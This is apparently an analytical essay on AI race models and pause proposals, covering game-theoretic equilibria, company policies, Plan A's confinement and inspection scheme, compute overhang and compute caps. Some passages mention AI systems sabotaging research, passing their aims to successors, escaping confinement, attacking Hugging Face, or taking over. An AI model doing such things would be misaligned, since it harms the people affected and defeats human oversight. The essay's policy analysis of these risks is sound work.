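Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$ drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. It chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The larger $\mu$ is, the more capability matters to winning and the less skimping on safety does. The winner avoids disaster with probability $s$, in which case it gets 1 and each loser gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. A team doesn't mind who wins if $e = 0$, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if $e = 1$.

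Suppose first that nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same $s$. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $d$ raises its chance of winning by $d/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $es$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut costs it $d$. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{ne},$$

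up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

Now suppose that everybody knows everybody's capability and the best team is ahead of the second by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. It prefers that to losing if $s - \Delta$ is greater than $(1 - e)s$. The leader therefore cannot safely go above

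$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the winner's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.25, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.8. In both cases the leader uses its lead to be safer, much as in Bostrom's unilateral pause, and each unit of lead allows more safety when enmity is lower.

The next table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's equilibria with full enmity and $\mu = 2$.

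| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Extra teams raise the danger partly because they shrink the expected gap between first and second place. Knowledge raises it because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that cutting safety a little will put it in front. Ignorance is the safest condition, though the ranking of the other two can reverse when enmity is low. Halving enmity lowers the three-team risk with full knowledge from 53% to 32%.

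*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by developers to share extreme profits. Such a promise has much the same effect as lowering enmity. The paper also points out that in the original model, a disaster is equally bad for every team. A team that expected to escape the worst of it would have less reason to be careful.

The model's main weakness as a guide to pausing is that its teams choose their safety level only once. A real developer can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again.

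### How more recent models differ

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between safety and speed. If the same total resources are split among more companies, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it comes. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects to lose from AGI on average, because holding back alone would not prevent it. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of companies is above or below that critical number.

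Gan estimates how much speed competition adds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses his usual takeoff model, but with several companies competing for a commercial prize. Under a rule that binds all of them, companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0025, enough to compensate for receiving their profits later. A racing company demands far more:

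$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 3 \times 0.0025 + 0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.083.$$

$N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value, and $\kappa$ measures how much arriving early helps to win the prize. Each company bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and a month's delay also reduces its chance of winning the prize. The threshold is 33 times as high as under the common rule.

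| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three companies, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

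Gan set $\kappa$ so that three racing companies would choose 50%, so the speed of the race is an assumption used to calculate how much competition must contribute to it. For any research share that all the companies choose, the table also keeps the industry's total danger the same regardless of how many companies there are. If each additional company adds danger of its own, companies may slow down as the number of competitors grows, although total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

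When one company in this model cuts its research to the common-rule level by itself, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Unilateral restraint therefore helps here, but most of the danger remains, and the restrained company is much less likely to win the prize.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, argue that profit-seeking rivals need not race. In their model, two firms can change their development speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and prepared institutions, rises at a fixed fraction $g$ of the maximum development speed. While either firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

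Let $\alpha - \beta$ be the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race side by side. If they stay at the safety threshold, profits grow at only $g(\alpha - \beta)$, but there is no risk. Both do better by staying there if the effective disaster rate from racing exceeds the growth they give up:

$$\lambda > (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta).$$

For example, if racing raises profits by 8% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the firms should jointly prefer to hold back once racing carries a risk of more than 4% a year. Each would still like to race while the other waits, however, and at low levels of danger this temptation makes racing the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At high levels, only restraint is stable.

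In the restrained equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader gets a chosen distance ahead of safety and then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. When the two firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause. A unilateral pause can therefore become a joint one when the rival catches up. Bostrom mentions this possibility, and in this equilibrium the firms don't need a government to enforce the joint pause.

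Sustaining restraint requires each firm to see what the other is doing. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Knowing a rival's capabilities has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where nobody can respond after choosing. Developers can watch and react over the months of a pause, so the later model is the better guide here. Gan's work also gives a reason for openness, because if every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and the incentive to race would disappear. However, foreign developers could read the findings too.

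Companies' own beliefs determine whether they are in the dangerous range where restraint is in their interest. The 75% catastrophe probability in Gan's scenario would put them far inside it. A company that believes the danger is small, or that its own safeguards make it an exception, will see less reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, so a company that cared about harm to everyone else would hold back sooner.

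Competition can even delay a release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may hold back a risky system so they can learn from what happens when rivals try theirs first. They also find the more familiar race to the bottom when moving first brings a large advantage.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players were also much more likely to choose it if their rival had done so in the previous round. The game was highly simplified, but this response makes a restrained equilibrium fragile, since one unsafe choice can set off another.

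### What the companies have done

Anthropic's safety policy has moved in the direction that the racing models predict. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its ability to build more capable models outpaced its safety procedures. The 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same dangerous capabilities without comparable protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It halted some training later that year after security incidents, but it decided on those halts case by case, so rivals cannot count on it to halt again.

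According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, more than 1,300 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted something that would apply to everyone, and did not call on any one company to slow down first.

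In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Since then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

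His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step. Evaluators do little to slow a company down, so Anthropic could take that step alone without losing its lead. The plan leaves the harder part, slowing down, to an agreement that also binds competitors. Evaluators could make such an agreement easier to keep, because hidden progress undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

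Other leaders responded favourably, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Karpf, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Fudenberg and Koh. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary and does not cover the speed of AI development, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, though audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work.

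*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. It proposes legislation instead, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

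Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates what these steps and the proposed law would achieve. The estimates are medians from the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland considers those for the 60–90 day period highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
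|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's voluntary measures would therefore reduce its lead only slightly. The waiting period Anthropic wants for everyone would use up most of a lead of a few months if only one company adopted it.

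### Whether pacing is in the leader's interest

Critics suspect that the front-runner has commercial reasons to favour pacing. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the winning company's direction. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, also sees a commercial advantage in pacing. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

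The suspicion is reasonable, because if every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front and can sell more of its computing capacity to customers while spending less on research. A follower has to stay behind for as long as the arrangement lasts. But the danger could still be real even if the leader benefits commercially from a slowdown. That benefit might even make the slowdown easier to maintain, because a company that earns more during it has less reason to break the agreement.

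The objection is stronger against particular rules than against slowing down in general. A rule that limited only the largest developers would mainly disadvantage the leaders. A licence that only large companies could afford would protect them from competition whether or not it reduced the danger.

### How much time a national lead allows

A law could remove the immediate problem among American companies by binding all of them at once. The US lead over China would then limit how long a pause could last. Many politicians want to increase this lead. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation", and Senator Chuck Schumer warning that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. The article itself criticises the idea of an AI race that a country must win at any cost.

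The belief that China would overtake a slower United States has critics too. *America First* argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether that country could slow down alone. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project points out that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to train on and less advanced algorithms to steal.

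The strength of this effect, like the catch-up time, depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader, which has not been measured. If the share is 81%, a halt in America eventually removes most of China's progress as well, but if it is 41%, the halt removes less than half, and a six-month lead lasts less than eight months. Anyone who argues that China depends on copying therefore has reason to think that a unilateral American pause would sacrifice less of America's lead than it appears to. The effect would be weaker if American companies stopped training but kept publishing their accumulated research, because Chinese developers would still have plenty to learn from it.

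Amodei and the AI Futures Project differ most over how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes for a year or two, which is close to the 12-month catch-up time and within the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants to secure. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

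Both positions rely on judgement about an unsolved research problem. If safety research needs a year, a country with a large compute advantage might be able to pause alone, although a single company with an equal rival could not. If it needs five years, that is far longer than any current estimate of the American lead, so China would have to slow down too.

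## Whether development can be held near human level

Two detailed proposals call for deliberately holding AI near human level. Bostrom proposes that developers reach human-level AI quickly and then pause, for months or a few years in most of his scenarios. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China approach that level slowly and stay there for five years.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

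Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths by curing disease and ageing, so waiting also leads to deaths. He counts only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model they live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching at once then raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

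A delay can still be worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk fast enough. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch, and $r$ the continuous yearly rate at which research reduces the risk. Life expectancy is highest if developers launch when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

The next table gives the waits that follow from this formula when the risk starts at 50%.

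| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% is already low enough | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Very slow research isn't worth waiting for, and very fast research soon finishes the job, so the longest waits come in between.

Bostrom's fuller model includes the burst of safety progress that he expects in the first year or so after AGI arrives. Researchers could then test the real system in confinement, and perhaps use it to help with the research, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which methods will still work on AGI. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy ("swift to harbor, slow to berth") is therefore to hurry towards AGI, to reach this productive period sooner, and to pause once it exists.

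A short, late pause also gives hardware little time to accumulate. But it means waiting with a more dangerous system, and a late pause makes catastrophe more likely in Gan's takeoff model if researchers learn nothing from it. Bostrom's advice therefore depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed.

How long a pause should last also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis, but he notes that his earlier work found even very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake if the delays lower the risk of extinction. Someone who gives future people much weight could accept his whole account of safety research and still want a far longer pause.

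### Plan A and its growing stock of compute

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen said the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

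Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped with some of the writing, explains that under the agreement the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Theیمissing 1.5% would still be a lot of hardware, about 300,000 H100-equivalents based on AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but they calculate that a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

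From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. The authors place the pause at expert level because they think people could still confine such systems, even hostile ones. They don't expect confinement to hold a superintelligence. The data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor the models. During the pause, billions of expert-level AIs work on alignment and most other problems.

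Those AIs need hardware, so Plan A lets the stock of chips keep growing and uses them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates the effect on overhang. Compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040, while the agreement holds back improvements in software. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and would take less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

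In Gan's takeoff model the effect is smaller, because ten times the compute makes research only about 3.2 times as fast. The same explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Even at these slower speeds, governments would have almost no time to respond.

Forbidden software methods accumulate as well. Under the agreement, companies must publish new methods, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods at once.

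Plan A's main safeguard is a threat to destroy computers. Under the plan, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted permission. China's data centres are in Canada, under the same arrangement in reverse. If either country cheats, the other cuts off permission and destroys the cheater's data centres.

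Forethought doubts that a government would carry out a threat to destroy data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its data centres and race. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. American leaders could have copied their model's weights elsewhere before the attack, so China might accept these losses and still be behind. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would give AIs control of weapons during a pause meant to find out whether people can trust them.

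Unlike a limit on compute, the plan doesn't set the speed of the 2040 restart. Once researchers are very confident that AIs share human aims, governments give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons and the agreement itself. In the scenario, an intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten says this timing is only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. The speed of the restart would therefore depend on how well people had judged the AIs, and if they had judged badly, ten thousand times the original compute would be available.

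### How long an agreement could hold

Growing hardware weakens an agreement even while both countries obey it, because a secret programme moves faster the later it begins. In Gan's model of a joint pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months if it began a year later. Inspectors who take ten months to notice cheating would therefore catch the earlier programme in time, but not the later one.

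Gan then asks how long both countries would choose to stay in. In his example each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. A cheat caught in time gets only the racing payoff. Cheating therefore stops being attractive when the chance of catching it in time is at least

$$\frac{3.2 - 2.5}{3.2 - 1} \approx 32\%.$$

Holding development near human level takes more monitoring when there is less time. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if it complies than if it races, so it won't accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

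| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

After month 18.9, both countries would rather race than keep paying for the agreement. If they also commit to the same safety research and let each other verify it, complying becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the example's three-year pause remains for a secret programme to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never begins. If restarting after an alarm takes two months, the baseline agreement lasts only 10.9 months.

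Gan chose the payoffs and costs behind these dates for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. They do show which changes matter, and a change in compute growth has one of the largest effects. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the baseline agreement would last only 10.9 months.

All these periods are far shorter than Plan A's five-year pause, but compute would be growing more slowly by the time of that pause. Forethought estimates that under Plan A it grows about 1.3-fold to twofold a year after 2033, while in Gan's example it quadruples every year. At the middle of Forethought's range, compute would grow tenfold during the pause, which takes 20 months in Gan's example. On that rough conversion, Plan A's pause would end slightly after Gan's baseline agreement fails, but before the agreement with verified safety research fails.

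Other features of Plan A make it harder to sustain. Forethought points out that China nearly catches up with the United States under the plan, because research becomes public and China gets a larger share of the world's compute. When two countries are equal, any secret progress immediately puts the one that cheats ahead. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals can't start if a six-month lead is decisive, and lasts about a year if a 12-month lead is needed. Countries in the model also freeze their AI when it has just automated coding, whereas those in Plan A would have expert-level AIs, which would presumably do secret research much faster.

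The agreement also depends on what a country would do after catching a cheat. In Gan's scenario, countries respond by restarting development, a threat that becomes less believable as racing becomes more dangerous. He gives a race an 80% chance of catastrophe, and at those odds the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. Plan A's threat to bomb a rival's data centres becomes more believable with fear, since a government terrified of the rival's AI has more reason to carry it out. An agreement might need both threats, because nobody knows how frightened future leaders will be.

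### What chip limits, caps and delays do to the surplus

Forethought prefers the opposite order, first banning new chip factories and data centres and then improving AI slowly through software. Less hardware would accumulate, so it would be less dangerous if the restrictions collapsed. The drawback is that adding compute may be a safer way to improve AI than changing the software. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in readable text, while those with less may have to rely on "neuralese", reasoning in the model's internal numbers, which people can't read. New software also leaks to secret projects more easily than new chips do.

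Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a stricter agreement, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely. The draft describes ways to locate and monitor existing chips, and a gradual path to the full agreement. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the main objections, that a complete halt would probably fall apart within years or decades and that it couldn't stop every secret project. A hidden stock of chips would also matter more under a complete halt, because a secret project might not face anything comparable to the billions of expert-level AIs that work openly in Plan A.

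A less drastic option is to cap the share of compute that companies use for capability research. Dean and Larsen estimated in November 2026 that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their sample disclosure, a company uses 64% before any cap. For a takeoff that would last 18 months at 64%, Gan's equation gives a delay of about nine months if the share is cut to 15%, so their estimate of a year is plausible.

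A fixed share soon becomes a weak limit, though. If a company's compute quadruples every year, 15% of its total after one year equals 60% of the original total. To keep research compute constant, regulators would have to lower the cap to under 4% after one year and under 1% after two. The forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends several layers of limits, starting with a hard cap on a company's total research compute. Its author thinks data-centre bans and six-month training pauses do more harm relative to the slowdown they achieve.

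Caps also require someone to check what the chips are doing. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, companies log every job, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals, which an outside auditor verifies. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could evade basic logging by mislabeling research or renting chips elsewhere. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that appears to be at the cap could be using 21%, or 40% more than allowed.

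Lifland and colleagues suggest another rule, under which companies would do research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This weakens the feedback loop and postpones the time when a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own aims. The rule has most of its effect late in the takeoff, when nine months makes the greatest difference to a model's ability. In Gan's model, a delay of this kind lowers the chance that the leading country's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But if a foreign rival keeps racing, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 87%, because the rival catches up while both countries' systems are at their most dangerous.

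These rules leave different surpluses behind, as the next table shows.

| Measure | What accumulates | What a developer could do at once if the rule ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new chips and data centres | Better methods | Use those methods on old hardware |
| Cap on the share for capability research | Hardware that serves customers | Move those chips to research |
| Delay on using new models for research | Newer models | Put the newest models to work on research |
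| Plan A | Hardware and forbidden methods | Use both together |

Development can restart gradually after any of these rules ends, but this helps only if the rule ends as planned. It therefore offers little protection if the rule collapses suddenly, which is what Forethought worries about.

Algorithms would keep improving under most of these measures. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that they have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. The best reply to this problem is their argument that progress depends on compute for experiments, so it would gradually slow towards zero if compute stopped growing altogether. But near human level, millions of AIs working as researchers might make up for some of the missing experiments.

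### Knowing where to stop

A pause at human level needs a test for when AI has reached it. AI systems' abilities are so uneven that people could reasonably disagree by years about when that happens. Companies would also have a strong interest in the answer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen and colleagues think such limits would help but that companies could evade them. For example, a developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Lifland and colleagues suggest an index of many benchmarks, some of them private so companies can't train for them, and outside evaluators who can test unreleased models.

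Limits on compute are easier to check than limits on intelligence, because inspectors can count chips. But a limit on chips alone can't stop development specifically at human level. Somebody still has to judge how capable AI has become and tighten the limit as methods improve.

Plan A doesn't require developers to stay as close to human level as its description suggests, because safety depends on whether people can still confine the system. A model that is superhuman at mathematics but can't escape its data centre would meet this standard, while one that is average at most things but brilliant at hacking would not. Developers also raise the capability ceiling in small steps, so a mistake should take them only slightly too far. This safeguard fails if a single step makes a safely confined model able to escape, which a jump in hacking ability might do.

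Bostrom would use safety tests to determine when a pause ends. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes a given test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. Such tests can identify a terrible system, because it keeps failing, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system could therefore pass a series of tests and still pose a risk that many people would find unacceptable.

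### Whether a pause would end, and in what position

Bostrom also worries that a brief pause could become permanent. When the launch date arrives, people may decide to wait a little longer, and do the same at each new date. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer more delay, even as old and sick people die waiting. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but that a single international body with wide powers might postpone the launch indefinitely.

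Plan A raises the opposite concern, that the agreement wouldn't last long enough. Astral Codex Ten notes that the main nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before lapsing in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or so. Both concerns are reasonable, because the strong enforcement that keeps an agreement from collapsing also makes it easier to prolong.

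How many people would die during a long pause depends on what expert-level AI can do in the meantime. At today's death rate, about 310 million people would die in five years. Astral Codex Ten expects fewer deaths because the AIs of the 2030s would cure various diseases during the pause. In Bostrom's simple formula, if the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, cutting the death rate by 90% before launch lengthens the best wait from 3.9 years to 7.6. He doubts that deaths would fall so quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials. A five-year pause would then mean many more deaths, but if Plan A is right about the cures, Bostrom's own reasoning supports a pause closer to the length it proposes.

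Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, objects more broadly that halting development and then resuming it leaves the world worse off. Forethought's analysis shows how this could happen under Plan A, since developers would resume with far more compute and China would be a much stronger rival. How much worse that is depends on the danger without a pause. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster adds little harm. But if the risk is only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could cause the explosion it is meant to control.

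A framework from Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suggests a reply. He says safe development needs safety progress, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when safety requires it. A halt that only holds capabilities back could easily end as Leicht fears. But if researchers use the halt to make systems safer and learn to measure their dangers, they may resume in a better position despite the extra hardware. The safety standards Carlsmith favours at each new level of capability would also keep developers from using all that hardware at once.

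Dean and Larsen answer the objection differently. They say that a year's delay from a compute cap would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Plan A's authors, told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should now regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If China refused, American companies could resume after a much shorter interruption than Plan A's, and with a much smaller surplus.

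Forethought's strongest reason for limiting hardware first is that governments could more easily reverse the decision. They can restrict chips now and build more later if they need the compute for safe systems, though that will take time. If they instead let the stock grow ten-thousandfold and then find that they can't verify what it is doing, they would have to persuade its owners to destroy it.
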